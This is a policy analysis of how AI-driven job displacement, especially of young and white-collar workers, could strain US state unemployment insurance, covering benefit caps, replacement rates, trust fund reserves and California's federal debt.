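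But these totals can hide a large change in a small group, such as young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 million to 5 million workers a month. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations fell about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in all other occupations grew about 10 percent. The exposed occupations now employ about 19 percent fewer young workers than they would if they had grown as fast as the others (89 rather than 110 for every 100 in 2022).

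Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the exposed occupations grew about 10 percent over the same period. Among software developers, employment has fallen sharply for the youngest and grown for those past their early thirties, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*.

Layoffs don't explain the gap. The rate at which young workers quit or lost their jobs has fallen since 2022, and it fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the others. The two groups diverged in hiring instead. The ADP sample is national, whereas the rise in claims among California's graduates came mostly from one region and a couple of industries, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

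How much of the hiring gap AI caused is much less certain:

- When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how many people in each occupation have degrees, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrank from 18 percentage points to 9. Education could be the real cause, or it could be how AI has its effect, since models are good at what college teaches.
- Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. Job postings also fell more in exposed occupations, but that decline started in 2022, as Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* notes.
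- A Danish study found the same age pattern, but the changes at individual firms had nothing to do with whether the firm encouraged its staff to use AI. Another study attributes the fall in junior hiring to remote work.
- Any hiring slump hits young office workers hardest, because many of them first look for work at 22 or later.

But the gap has kept widening, from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026, long after interest rates peaked. It is also concentrated in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI. Young workers' employment has not fallen in the same way in occupations where people mostly use AI as a helper. AI is probably part of the cause, but the evidence doesn't show how large a part.

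More recent readings are mixed. Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard* shows that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs highly exposed to AI was down 3 percent over the year in July, compared with 4.3 percent in June. July was the 34th straight month of decline. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) shows that the difference in job postings between the most and least exposed occupations narrowed from 40 percent in July to 29 percent in September. But Goldman reports that unemployment among young tech workers has risen above the rate for tech workers as a whole.

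### Why a hiring shock doesn't appear in claims

An unemployment claim starts when someone loses a job. Suppose a firm has 100 analysts and 15 quit or retire in a year. If it replaces none of them, it ends the year with 85 analysts and no unemployment claims, because people who quit generally can't collect benefits, and neither can the graduates it would otherwise have hired.

In the ADP data, workers aged 22 to 25 held about 7 percent of jobs in 2022, and more than half of those jobs were in the exposed occupations. A 21-percentage-point difference in growth for young workers in those occupations equals a little under 1 percent of all jobs in the sample over three and a half years. That is a sizeable loss of openings, and it could happen without any new unemployment insurance claims.

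Slower hiring may still raise benefit costs, because people who lose jobs for other reasons take longer to find new ones and draw more weeks of benefits. Total weeks paid can therefore rise while new claims stay low.

### Why pace matters

An occupation can shrink a great deal without layoffs if it shrinks slowly. If an occupation has 100,000 workers with 40-year careers, spread evenly by age, about 2,500 of them retire each year. If the number of jobs falls by 2 percent a year, retirements cover the whole decline and leave room for about 500 new hires in the first year. After ten years, the occupation is 18 percent smaller.

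Suppose 30,000 of the jobs disappear in two years. Retirements account for about 5,000 of them. The other 25,000 workers have to find a different kind of work, and no one new can enter the occupation.

Quits do little to absorb white-collar job loss. An analyst who moves to another firm reduces the first firm's staff but still needs an analyst's job. Once most firms stop hiring, fewer people risk quitting, so a firm that wants to shrink has to lay people off.

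Adjusting career choices also takes time. A student who sees fewer openings for programmers can train for something else, but someone halfway through a degree or fifteen years into the job has much less room to change. At the present pace, young people seem to be adjusting. Their gains in less exposed occupations offset most of their losses in exposed ones, so total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by only about 2 percent from late 2022 to mid-2026. This supports the optimists' view that slow change is manageable, though the employment figures don't measure whether the new jobs are as good.

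Automation has usually come in bursts. Lichtenberg reported in November that the share of workers in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, fell in the downturns of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and never recovered. Joseph Briggs, a Goldman economist, concludes that automation does limited damage while the economy is healthy and speeds up in a slowdown. Goldman expects low hiring and few layoffs to continue for about another year, and AI displacement to have a larger effect after that.

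Briggs estimates that AI could displace up to 9 percent of workers during the transition. If all of them were laid off over ten years, the monthly layoff rate, now about 1 percent, would rise by less than 0.1 percentage points. The same number of layoffs over two years would raise it by nearly 0.4 points, or more than a third. Only the two-year case would affect the benefit system like a recession.

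Some skeptics doubt that white-collar jobs will disappear quickly. The political writer Richard Hanania argues that managers keep staff for reasons unrelated to output, such as loyalty or a wish to avoid guilt about cutting jobs. This may well be true in good years, but the record of routine jobs suggests that such reasons count for less in a recession.

### What fast displacement would look like

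No single data series would settle the matter. Natural disasters, seasonal swings and ordinary downturns also move claims and the unemployment rate, as Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) points out. Comparing exposed workers with less exposed ones over several months is more useful. The thresholds in the table are rough judgments.

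| Measure | Latest reading | What would suggest fast displacement |
|---|---|---|
| California claims from highly exposed occupations | About 49,800 a month, October 2026 | A rise beyond the normal range for three months or more, while claims from other occupations hold steady |
| California claims from exposed workers with bachelor's degrees | About 16,000 a month, May 2026 | More than the 2023 peak of 22,000, with increases outside the Bay Area and tech |
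| Rate at which experienced workers leave exposed jobs | Lower than in 2022 | A rise that less exposed jobs don't share |
| Rise in unemployment since 2022, most and least exposed fifths | 0.77 and 0.85 points | The most exposed fifth clearly ahead |
| National monthly layoff rate | 1 percent, September 2026 | About 1.4 percent, with exposed industries leading |

The 2023 tech layoffs raised claims among California's graduates by about 9,000 a month but produced no clear break in the statewide figures. A shock would have to be larger or more widespread to stand out. In late October, a Goldman memo warned that AI's effects on employment had spread beyond tech to finance, telecommunications and administrative services (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). If layoffs follow in those industries, they should show up in California's claims within a month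 or two.

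## How much of a high earner's pay unemployment insurance replaces

If layoffs spread to finance and administrative offices, workers' unemployment benefits will depend less on their old salaries than on the state they worked in. A product manager earning $180,000 a year, like the one in the Citrini memo, makes $3,462 a week. A benefit of half her pay would be $1,731 a week, but California caps benefits at $450, or 13 percent of her pay.

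State caps on weekly benefits ranged from $235 in Mississippi to $1,152 in Washington State in March 2026, according to NELP's *UI Benefits Have Not Kept Up with the Rise in Unemployment*. The table compares the product manager's benefits in four states, assuming a steady salary and a formula designed to replace half of it.

| State | Weekly cap | Salary at which the cap starts to bite | Share of her weekly pay | Weeks | Most she can collect |
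|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama | $275 | $28,600 | 8% | 14 | $3,850 |
| California | $450 | $46,800 | 13% | 26 | $11,700 |
| New York | $869 | about $90,400 | 25% | 26 | $22,594 |
| Washington | $1,152 | about $119,800 | 33% | 26 | $29,952 |

Even in Washington, unemployment insurance replaces only a third of this high earner's pay while benefits last, and about 17 percent of a year's salary in total. In Alabama, the total is 2 percent.

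A cap can also limit benefits for people well below the top of the pay scale. In 2025 New York raised its weekly cap from $504 to $869. According to Littler's *New York State Drastically Increases the Maximum Weekly Unemployment Insurance Benefit*, 27 percent of the people then collecting benefits qualified for the new maximum, and another 28 percent got a smaller increase. Raising a cap helps only people whose benefits it limited, so more than half of New York's recipients had probably been at the old maximum. Most states' increases are smaller than New York's. Michigan raised its cap from $446 to $530 in January 2026 (State of Michigan, *Unemployment weekly benefit rate increases January 1, 2026*, 2025), which would increase the share of the product manager's pay that benefits replace from 13 to 15 percent.

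The usual standard for a cap on weekly benefits is two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage. The federal Advisory Council on Unemployment Compensation last confirmed it in 1996, and the National Academy of Social Insurance (2023) found that only one state and one other jurisdiction met it in 2022. Meeting the standard would help clerks and teachers a lot but product managers much less. Under a formula that replaces half of pay, anyone earning up to a third more than the state average would receive the full half. Someone earning twice the average would recover only a third of her pay, and someone earning three times the average would recover 22 percent.

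Flat top-ups also replace a smaller share of a high earner's pay. In the spring of 2020, Congress added $600 a week to every benefit, an amount meant to replace roughly all of a worker's lost income (Evermore 2026, *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't*). In California, this raised the maximum benefit to $1,050 a week, which was 109 percent of previous pay for a clerk who had earned $50,000 a year but 30 percent for a product manager who had earned $180,000. The supplement lapsed in July 2020 and later came back at $300.

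### Taxes, severance and side work

Benefits are exempt from payroll tax but count as taxable income, so the amount a claimant keeps depends on when in the year she loses her job. The product manager took home about $2,583 a week after federal taxes but before state tax. If her job ends on December 31 and she has no other income in the new year, her $11,700 in benefits is less than the $16,100 standard deduction, so she owes no federal income tax on it. Benefits then replace 17 percent of her take-home pay.

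If her job ends on June 30, her benefits are added to $90,000 in wages and taxed at 22 percent, which comes to $2,574. That leaves her $351 a week, or 14 percent of her former take-home pay. Her employer withheld tax as if she would earn a full year's salary, so she is due a refund of about $2,400 even after the tax on her benefits, but it arrives the following spring. During the pandemic, Congress exempted the first $10,200 of benefits from federal tax. The same exemption would cover most of what California pays her.

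Severance matters more than either. Three months' pay is $45,000, nearly four times the most that California's unemployment insurance would give her. No federal law requires employers to offer severance, and some states count it against benefits. In Maryland, where benefits are capped at $430 a week, severance reduces the weekly payment, according to *Maryland Unemployment Benefits and Severance Pay Rules*, a guide from the job-search company NextChapter. If a state spreads severance over the following weeks at the old rate of pay, a high earner gets no benefits until it runs out. A short package only delays her first check, but one worth more than six months' pay would make her lose some weeks of benefits for good, because she has to collect all 26 weeks within a 52-week benefit year.

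Part-time work reduces benefits too. Alabama ignores earnings up to a third of the weekly benefit, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Significant Provisions of State Unemployment Insurance Laws Effective January 2026* (2026). For someone receiving the maximum benefit, that is about $92. If the state deducts the rest dollar for dollar, as states usually do, $367 of earnings ends the benefit for that week. At her old hourly rate, the product manager would earn that much in a little over four hours of consulting.

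### Who collects nothing

All of these figures assume that she collects benefits, and many unemployed people don't. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Characteristics of Unemployment Insurance Applicants and Benefit Recipients* reports that in 2022 only 26 percent of unemployed people who had worked in the past 12 months had applied for benefits. The widely repeated figure that about three in four did not apply is right for this group, but it leaves out most new graduates and anyone out of work for more than a year. The share of all unemployed people who did not apply was probably higher.

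*AI layoffs are coming* (Munis, 2026) reports that 55 percent of those who didn't apply for unemployment insurance thought they weren't eligible, and another 17 percent expected to start a new job soon. Only about 55 percent of those who did apply received benefits. Multiplying the share who applied by the share of applicants who received benefits gives about 14 percent of the recently employed who were getting them.

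Those figures come from a year when hiring was strong, which helps explain why some people saw no need to apply. They also cover everyone who was out of work, including people who quit. Professionals who lose their jobs in mass layoffs apply at higher rates. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, a Columbia University professor who has studied unemployment insurance applications, told Munis that people with more education and higher earnings are much more likely to apply. The California data are consistent with this, since the 58 percent who filed after layoffs that employers blamed on AI is more than twice the national share.

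The recipiency rate, the share of unemployed people who receive benefits, varies widely by state. In 2024 it was under 9 percent in Kentucky and nearly 59 percent in Minnesota, according to NELP's *Seven Ways States Can Support More Workers with UI* (2025). The St. Louis Fed's *Unemployment Insurance Eligibility, Replacement and Takeup Rates across the U.S* (2026) uses survey data from 1996 to 2016 to separate the effects of eligibility (the share of the unemployed who meet the state's rules) and take-up (the share of eligible people who claim). Eligibility ranged from 30.5 percent in Alaska to 70.3 percent in New Hampshire. Alaska's take-up was among the highest, at least 73.5 percent, so most of its unemployed went without benefits because they were ineligible. In Texas and Florida, fewer than six in ten eligible people claimed.

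The rules exclude new graduates, the self-employed and most people who quit. Quitting over harassment or a breach of workplace law can count as good cause, but the worker may have to prove it. A quarter of applicants say their former employer tried to contest their claim, and experience rating gives employers a reason to do so.

People who stop looking for work also lose their benefits, and AI could make this group large. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, describe a scenario of major permanent job loss in which unemployment ends up 2 percentage points higher and the share of adults in the labor force falls by 4 points. They present it as an illustration and don't estimate its probability. If it came true, most of the people without work would be outside unemployment insurance, however generous its benefits were.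 In August, the Trump administration proposed a federal rule that would require claimants to make more job searches each week, according to CBS News' *Trump administration proposes stricter work search rules to qualify for unemployment benefits* (2026). The rule would be hardest to satisfy in occupations with few openings.

### Whether a low benefit matters to people who earned a lot

A benefit worth 13 percent of pay does little harm if the claimant can live on savings until she finds work. How long she can do that comes down to one division:

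weeks she can last = (savings + total benefits) / weekly spending

Suppose the product manager has $40,000 in liquid assets, receives no severance and cuts her spending to $1,600 a week. Without benefits, her money would last 25 weeks. With benefits, it would last 27 weeks in Alabama, 32 in California and 44 in Washington. California's $11,700 in benefits covers about seven weeks of her spending, but it would cover nearly 17 weeks for a clerk there who earned $50,000 and spends $700 a week.

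On these numbers, her savings matter much more than her benefits. The formula also shows who is in trouble. A household with a large mortgage and little cash is in a bad position at any salary, and a high income doesn't guarantee a large bank balance. With $10,000 in savings and the same spending, the product manager would last 13 weeks in California. She would run out of money halfway through her benefits, because $450 a week covers barely a quarter of what she spends. (The division overstates it a little in that case, since it counts checks she hasn't yet received. The true figure is under nine weeks.)

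Most research on the value of unemployment benefits is about people unlike laid-off high earners. Birinci and See (2023), in *Labor Market Responses to Unemployment Insurance*, found that insurance is worth more to recipients with little wealth, who make up most of those who collect. Poschke and Yang (2025) found that a disproportionate share of unemployment falls on a small group of people with unstable work histories, low pay and few savings. A layoff wave among professionals would bring in people with more savings but much bigger fixed bills, so past claimants are a poor guide to how they would cope.

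NELP (2025) found that unemployed workers who received benefits were significantly less likely than those who didn't to report trouble affording food or housing. Benefits may not explain the whole difference, because people need a record of steady earnings to qualify. One in five applicants called the benefit level inadequate, which seems low given how little most states pay. Complaints were more common in states that pay less and for fewer weeks.

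How long a job search lasts may matter more than the size of the benefit check. Horsley (2026), in *It's taking longer to find a new job after losing one*, reports that people who lose their jobs are taking longer to find new ones, and that nearly four in ten run out of benefits before they do. *How Many Weeks of Unemployment Compensation Are Available?*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research institute, lists 16 states that provide fewer than 26 weeks. Arkansas stops at 12, Iowa at 16, and Missouri and South Carolina at 20. In 11 of the 16, the limit depends on the state's unemployment rate, as Extended Benefits do, and layoffs in one city may barely change that rate.

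Running out of money can also affect a worker's next job. Griffy (2019) used a national household survey and differences in states' replacement rates to show that borrowing limits change what people earn after unemployment. The likely reason is that someone who can't borrow has to take the first job she is offered.

The product manager's choice also affects federal tax revenue. If she holds out for a $120,000 job, she will owe $17,570 a year in federal income tax, compared with $3,220 if she drives for Uber at $45,000. The one-year difference of $14,350 is more than all the benefits California would pay her. This supports higher benefits only if the $120,000 job exists. If AI has removed most such jobs, a longer search uses up her savings and she still ends up driving for Uber.

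### Why economists defend caps

The most obvious defense of a low cap is that it protects the trust fund. The tax also raises a question of fairness, because a California employer can owe as much for a part-time cashier as for a product manager. If the state used that tax to pay the product manager $1,731 a week, cashiers' employers would be helping to insure people who earn ten times as much as cashiers do.

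The other defense concerns incentives. Benefits protect people's spending, but they also make it easier to stay out of work. Economists usually weigh the two with a condition that goes back to Martin Baily's work in 1978, which Raj Chetty generalized in 2006. In its simplest approximate form, higher benefits are worth having as long as

γ × (Δc/c) > ε

Here Δc/c is the share by which a household cuts its spending after a job loss, γ measures how much people dislike such drops, and ε is the percentage by which time out of work lengthens when benefits rise by 1 percent. If γ is 2 and ε is 0.4, benefits are too low whenever spending falls by more than 20 percent. A state sets one cap for both a professional with a year's pay in the bank, who might cut her spending by 10 percent, and a colleague with the same salary, a new mortgage and no savings, who might cut hers by 40 percent. The cap does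 the first no harm but is far too low for the second.

Setty and Yedid-Levi (2020) make the fullest case for caps in *On the Provision of Unemployment Insurance when Workers are Ex-ante Heterogeneous*. They modeled an economy whose workers differ in skill, pay and risk of losing their jobs, and can save but can't borrow freely. In the model, more generous benefits give workers more bargaining power, so wages rise and firms create fewer jobs. Setty and Yedid-Levi then looked for the combination of replacement rate and cap that maximizes total welfare.

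The best system in the model has a higher replacement rate and a lower benefit cap than the present one. Benefits in the model now replace between 12 and 40 percent of pay, depending on the worker. Under the best system they would replace between 5 and 79 percent, with the lowest rates for the highest earners, and the average would fall from 33 to 27 percent. By that standard, the 13 percent of pay that California replaces for the product manager is too high.

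The result depends on who loses jobs. Low-skilled workers are unemployed more often, so they draw benefits more often and the system moves money toward them. Setty and Yedid-Levi cite average unemployment rates of 2.8 percent for male college graduates and 8.7 percent for high-school dropouts between 1996 and 2014. A white-collar shock could narrow that gap. Their model describes a steady state with no recessions and gives each skill group a fixed risk of job loss, so it can't show what should happen when a safe group suddenly becomes risky.

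Even in a version of the model where everyone faces the same chance of unemployment, the best policy replaces a smaller share of a high earner's pay, because the welfare measure favors equality and a cap redistributes income. A low cap therefore makes sense if unemployment insurance is partly meant to narrow income gaps, but it leaves high earners underinsured if the purpose is to protect workers against losing their own pay. The Congressional Research Service lists two objectives for the system, partial wage replacement and stabilizing the economy in recessions, and redistribution is not one of them. Setty and Yedid-Levi also find that when the government can redesign income taxes at the same time, the best average replacement rate drops to 17 percent, because taxes do some of the redistributing.

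### When jobs are scarce

The incentive argument weakens when jobs are scarce. If ten people apply for every opening, one applicant who searches less hard mostly changes which of them gets the job. Total employment barely changes, so ε is small and higher benefits cost the economy less. People also stay out of work longer and use up more of their savings, which makes the insurance more valuable. In some models of unemployment insurance over the business cycle, the best policy is therefore to raise benefits in recessions.

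Birinci and See (2024), in *The Implications of Labor Market Heterogeneity on Unemployment Insurance Design*, matched state laws to individual records to estimate who qualifies for unemployment insurance, who claims it and how much of their pay it replaces. When they extended a standard model to match those patterns, the best policy became substantially more generous. This also supports spending more on unemployment insurance overall, but it doesn't settle whether the extra money should go to higher caps. The evidence on wealth suggests that much of it should go to people well below the cap.

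AI could leave programmers with almost nowhere to apply while nurses and electricians choose between offers. Higher benefits would then do little harm by weakening programmers' incentive to find work if they kept looking for programming jobs. They would do more harm if they delayed a move into work that employers still need done. Longer benefits during retraining would avoid some of that delay. The U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act*, a bill from October 2026, combines a minimum for state benefit caps with a "transition wage program" for people who retrain.

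A low benefit cap has mixed effects on how well unemployment insurance stabilizes the economy. A household with no savings is more likely to spend a benefit dollar at once than a product manager with $40,000 in the bank, so each dollar paid under a low cap leads to more spending. But a low cap also does little to prevent the drop in well-paid households' spending that the pessimists expect.

### How other countries treat high earners

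Germany ties benefits much more closely to pay. It replaces 60 percent of previous net earnings, or 67 percent for parents, up to an earnings ceiling well above the average wage. Workers and employers pay contributions up to the same ceiling, so well-paid people finance much of their own higher benefits. Most workers under 50 with a full contribution record can draw benefits for a year.

Denmark replaces up to 90 percent of earlier pay for as long as two years, but under a low cap, so a low-paid worker recovers most of her wage while an engineer recovers perhaps half or less. Joining an unemployment fund is voluntary, and many unions and insurers sell top-up cover to members who earn more than the cap protects. Britain's contribution-based Jobseeker's Allowance pays a flat weekly sum for up to six months, regardless of former pay. For someone on a professional salary, it replaces even less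 than California's $450 a week does.

The Danish arrangement could keep the public benefit cheap in the United States while high earners pay for their own top-up cover, but it works best when layoffs are scattered. An insurer that sold top-ups to American programmers now would attract the ones who already expected to lose their jobs, and if AI cut demand for programmers everywhere, most of its customers would claim in the same year. Selling through a union or an employer reduces the first problem because everyone in the group joins, but private insurers would still need large reserves or a government guarantee to cover simultaneous claims.

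## Whether state unemployment systems could pay for a surge

Most states have saved less than the recommended minimum for paying unemployment benefits in a recession. On January 1, 2026, only 18 of the 53 state programs met that minimum, an average high cost multiple of 1.0, down from 31 at the start of 2020. According to the U.S. Department of Labor, the trust funds together held $75.3 billion, while California and the U.S. Virgin Islands owed the federal government $21.4 billion, all but $20 million of it owed by California.

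New York is an example of how the multiple works. Its fund held $724 million, or 0.10 percent of the year's wages in jobs that UI covers. In the state's three most expensive years, benefits averaged 1.58 percent of wages.

0.10 / 1.58 = 0.06

Without new tax money, the fund would last about three weeks at that recession rate and only about three months at 2025's benefit costs. The three-week estimate is probably a little too long, because the recession rate comes from years before New York raised its cap on weekly benefits.

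Many of the states that meet the minimum are small, such as Wyoming and Maine. Several large states with many office jobs fall well short, including Texas (0.04), Illinois (0.23), Massachusetts (0.25) and New Jersey (0.40). North Carolina (1.29), Utah (1.15) and Maryland (1.04) do better. Each state pays its own claims, so the national total is a poor guide to whether states could pay for a concentrated shock. For example, Oregon has $7 billion, nearly a tenth of the total, but can't lend it to California.

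### What capped claims would cost

A benefit cap that fails a high earner also protects the fund that pays her. Suppose 100,000 Californians lose well-paid jobs and draw the maximum for 26 weeks:

100,000 × $450 × 26 = $1.17 billion

If all of them had earned $180,000 and California replaced half their pay, the bill would be $4.5 billion. The state's cap on weekly benefits cuts that by about three-quarters. The average California benefit was $377 a week in September 2025, according to *Quick Statistics* from the California EDD, which runs the state's program. A laid-off product manager therefore costs the fund about a fifth more per week than a typical claimant. A long job search would add more to the cost than her higher salary does, since the average claim nationally lasts about 15 weeks.

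The next table covers the four states from the earlier benefits comparison. The last column shows how many capped claims each fund could pay in full if it had no other claims and collected no more tax.

| State | Trust fund, January 2026 | Average high cost multiple | Most one claimant can collect | Capped claims the fund could pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama | $1.22 billion | 1.15 | $3,850 | about 317,000 |
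| California | $20 million | 0.00 | $11,700 | about 1,700 |
| New York | $724 million | 0.06 | $22,594 | about 32,000 |
| Washington | $3.72 billion | 0.60 | $29,952 | about 124,000 |

Alabama's fund is a third the size of Washington's but could pay more than twice as many capped claims, because each claim costs much less. California's cap is also low, but its fund is empty, so it would have to borrow almost from the first week. Half a million capped claims there would cost $5.85 billion. A million, or about one in fifteen covered workers, would cost $11.7 billion, roughly two-thirds of what the state owed after its first year of pandemic borrowing.

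The Goldman economist Joseph Briggs estimates that AI could displace up to 9 percent of workers, or about 14 million of the people UI covers. If they all drew the current average benefit of $469 a week for 26 weeks, the cost would be roughly $171 billion nationally. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Outlook* expects states to pay about $41 billion in regular benefits for fiscal year 2026, which ended in September. If the layoffs were spread over two years, the annual total, including that $41 billion, would be about $126 billion, almost exactly what states paid in fiscal 2020. States take in about $47 billion a year in tax and interest, so the first year's shortfall would empty their funds even if they could pool them.

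Spread over ten years, the same layoffs would add $17 billion a year in costs, and employers' state taxes would have to rise by about 38 percent to cover them. Both estimates are somewhat high because some people would never file and others would find work before their benefits ran out. Layoffs over two years would also strain some states much more than others.

### Why a $300,000 salary raises no more than a $30,000 one

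California taxes only the first $7,000 of a worker's annual pay, so its unemployment fund collects at most $434 a year for either a $30,000 job or a $300,000 job. After a layoff, the lower-paid worker can collect up to $7,500 in benefits and the higher-paid worker up to $11,700. Washington taxes the first $78,200, so at any given tax rate the $300,000 job brings in 2.6 times as much as the $30,000 job.

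California's unemployment fund loses no more revenue when an employer cuts a lawyer's job than when it cuts a cashier's, which is a small advantage in a wave of white-collar layoffs. But the fund also gained no revenue as lawyers' pay rose over the decades.

The early federal minimum for taxable wages, $3,000 per worker a year, included more than 90 percent of wages in jobs covered by unemployment insurance (UI), according to *Back to the base-ics* (Raderman, 2026), a study for the Niskanen Center, a think tank. Congress has raised that minimum only three times since 1940, most recently in 1983, while the ceiling on wages subject to Social Security tax has adjusted automatically since the 1970s. In California, the share of wages subject to UI tax fell from 19 percent in 2004 to 11 percent in 2023.

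According to Raderman, 22 states had laws as of 2025 that index the wage base, usually to the state's average wage. Another eight use a trigger that raises the base when the trust fund runs low. The other 20 and the District of Columbia leave changes to the legislature.

| | Indexed | Trigger | Legislature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wages taxed, 2000 | 52.5% | 29.3% | 29.3% |
| Share of wages taxed, 2023 | 53.2% | 18.7% | 20.8% |
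| Average benefit as a share of average wage, 2023 | 39.5% | 27.6% | 30.2% |
| Reserves as a share of the costliest year's benefits, 2014–23 average | 72% | 32% | 37% |
| States with federal loans in 2010 | 41% | 40% | 69% |
| States with federal loans in the pandemic recession | 28% | 38% | 36% |

States that index their taxable wage base pay more generous benefits and still save more. States that don't index it set tax rates about half a percentage point higher but raise about three-fifths as much relative to total wages, because they tax a smaller share of pay.

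The comparison doesn't prove that indexing caused the difference, because states that chose to index may have been more careful with their funds anyway. Raderman also acknowledges that indexing worked because those states' bases were already broad. New York's new law will hold its base at only about 16 percent of the average wage. A broad base doesn't guarantee good reserves, either. Minnesota and New Jersey both tax more than $40,000 of each worker's pay, yet their multiples are 0.30 and 0.40.

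A state with a narrow tax base can still keep its fund solvent. Arkansas taxes the same $7,000 as California and has a multiple of 1.06, but it pays benefits for at most 12 weeks. So a state can stay solvent by taxing more or by paying less, and the record of the indexed states is good evidence that it can do so without low benefits.

States whose funds are in debt, though, often cut benefits or keep them low. Nine states shortened their benefits after the 2007–09 recession, and officials in five of them told federal auditors that rebuilding the fund was a key reason. New York's higher benefit cap took effect only after the state paid off its federal loan. A state that borrows to cover a surge in white-collar claims can pay every claim on time and still leave workers who lose their jobs later with smaller or shorter benefits.

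### California's debt in a good year

California began borrowing in 2020 and owed $17.8 billion by the end of that year. Its debt peaked at $23.8 billion in August 2021. Of the 22 states that borrowed during the pandemic, only California has not repaid, according to *UI Fund Debt Projected to Reach $22 Billion* (2026) from CalTax, a California taxpayers' association. CalTax also reports that the state forecasts a debt of $22 billion at the end of 2026 and $21.4 billion at the end of 2027.

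California's unemployment fund pays out more than it collects, and a weak economy isn't the cause. The state's unemployment rate had fallen for 11 months in a row by October 2026, to 5.0 percent, according to Newsroom America's *California Added 148,700 Jobs in 2026 as Unemployment Fell* (2026). California EDD put the fund's receipts at around $5 billion a year, and the state had already paid $5.1 billion in benefits by September 2025. In early 2024, the state's Legislative Analyst's Office called the gap a structural deficit in *California Economy and Taxes*.

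California's state unemployment taxes can't rise automatically, because employers have been on the highest schedule since 2004, so any automatic increase has to come from the federal surcharge. California employers lost 1.2 percentage points of their federal tax credit for 2025. For 2026 the reduction is 1.5 points, or $105 per worker on top of the usual $42. A second penalty, for states whose taxes fall far short of benefit costs, could add 3.8 points (Coniglio, 2026, *California and Virgin Islands May Face Credit Reduction for 2026*), which would bring the total federal tax to $413 per worker. California can ask for a waiver of this penalty, and it got one for 2025 (EY, 2025).

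By the end of 2025, employers had paid about $2.4 billion in higher taxes because of the debt. CalTax says they "have paid" $5.97 billion, but that figure includes $3.6 billion in forecast collections for 2026 and 2027. The surcharge mostly fills the annual gap between benefits and state taxes, so it barely reduces the debt. The state pays the interest from its general budget, and the California Department of Finance's *Amendment to and Addition of Various Budget Bill Items* estimates it at $668 million for 2026–27.

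The Labor Department projects that states will still owe $9.6 billion in the fall of 2031, even though it assumes that national unemployment stays at 3.7 percent from 2027 to 2031. Presumably, California will owe nearly all of it. A surge in claims before then would add to a loan that California was still repaying from the last surge.

California could still pay its claims. Federal law entitles the state to keep borrowing, and the federal loan account can borrow from the Treasury, which it owed $15 billion at the end of fiscal 2025. Repayment would fall more heavily, relative to wages, on employers of low-paid workers. The full federal tax for 2026 is $147 per worker, which is about 1 percent of a part-time cashier's $15,000 wage and 0.05 percent of a $300,000 salary. If AI companies and banks laid off their analysts, restaurants and shops would make much of the repayment.

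### What the pandemic tested

In March 2020, new weekly claims rose from 211,000 to 6.6 million. The previous record was 695,000, in October 1982. Congress responded with three emergency programs. One covered people whom regular UI excludes, such as the self-employed. Another added weeks of benefits, and the third added a flat weekly supplement. According to Evermore, the whole effort paid $850 billion to 53 million people.

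Regular state programs paid $187 billion in fiscal 2020 and 2021, or 22 percent of total unemployment benefits, according to the Labor Department. The federal weekly supplement cost $438 billion, the program for workers excluded from regular benefits $130 billion, and the extra weeks of benefits $90 billion. State borrowing peaked at $54.7 billion in April 2021, and many states used federal pandemic aid to avoid or repay trust fund loans.

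Congress will spend enormous sums on the unemployed when the need is sudden and widespread, which is evidence against the pessimists' assumption that Washington would respond too slowly to matter. The evidence is weaker for a white-collar shock, because layoffs in a few industries and cities could do a lot of damage while national output kept growing, and members of Congress from other places might see no emergency.

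Federal help was erratic even in 2020. While Congress argued over a replacement for the lapsed $600 supplement, the president created a stopgap called Lost Wages Assistance. It ran out of money on September 5, before half the states had it working. In December he signed an extension days before millions of people would have lost benefits, but payments still paused while states reprogrammed their computers.

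### Whether the agencies could handle it

State agencies did much worse than Congress. In April 2020, nearly every state computer system crashed, according to Evermore, who blames decades of neglect. By May, international crime rings were flooding the new programs with fake claims, and some states temporarily stopped all payments while they worked out how to block the fraud.

Other failures came from rules that changed after states had started paying. Several states asked applicants only once whether COVID-19 was the reason they were out of work. In the fall, the Labor Department told those states they needed an answer for every week. The states had to write to everyone they had paid under the program for excluded workers, and they treated anyone who didn't reply as overpaid, including people who had never seen the notice.

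A white-collar shock would probably bring far fewer claims than the pandemic did. If Briggs's 14 million people lost their jobs evenly over two years and all filed, they would add about 135,000 claims a week to early November's 195,000. The total of 330,000 would be about half the 1982 record and a twentieth of the pandemic peak. Most state agencies could probably process ordinary claims on that scale, though those in states like California could face a much sharper rise than the national average.

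New programs are the bigger danger, because states would have to build any extra benefit for displaced professionals on the systems that failed in 2020. A supplement tied to each person's former pay would be harder to program than a flat $600 a week.

Money for administration has mostly arrived after claims surged. In fiscal 2020 the number of people receiving a first payment rose almost sixfold, to 29.7 million, while administrative spending rose by less than half, to $5.9 billion. Spending peaked at $7.9 billion the next year and fell to $4.6 billion by fiscal 2025. The president's budget for 2027 assumes $4.2 billion, about 5 percent more than in 2019, although prices have risen by more than a quarter since then.

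In 2021 Congress set aside $2 billion to fight fraud and make payments faster and fairer. According to Evermore, it cut that funding by half in 2023, and in 2025 the Trump administration took back money that states had already received. CapRadio's *US tells states to deal with unemployment fraud* (2026) reports that the Labor Department warned states in June 2026 that it could withhold administrative funds if they failed to combat fraud. *Trump is threatening unemployment funds in California, other states* (Alms, 2026) describes a directive aimed at six states with Democratic governors. The pandemic fraud was real, and states need better defenses against it, but an agency that loses administrative money has less to spend on them.

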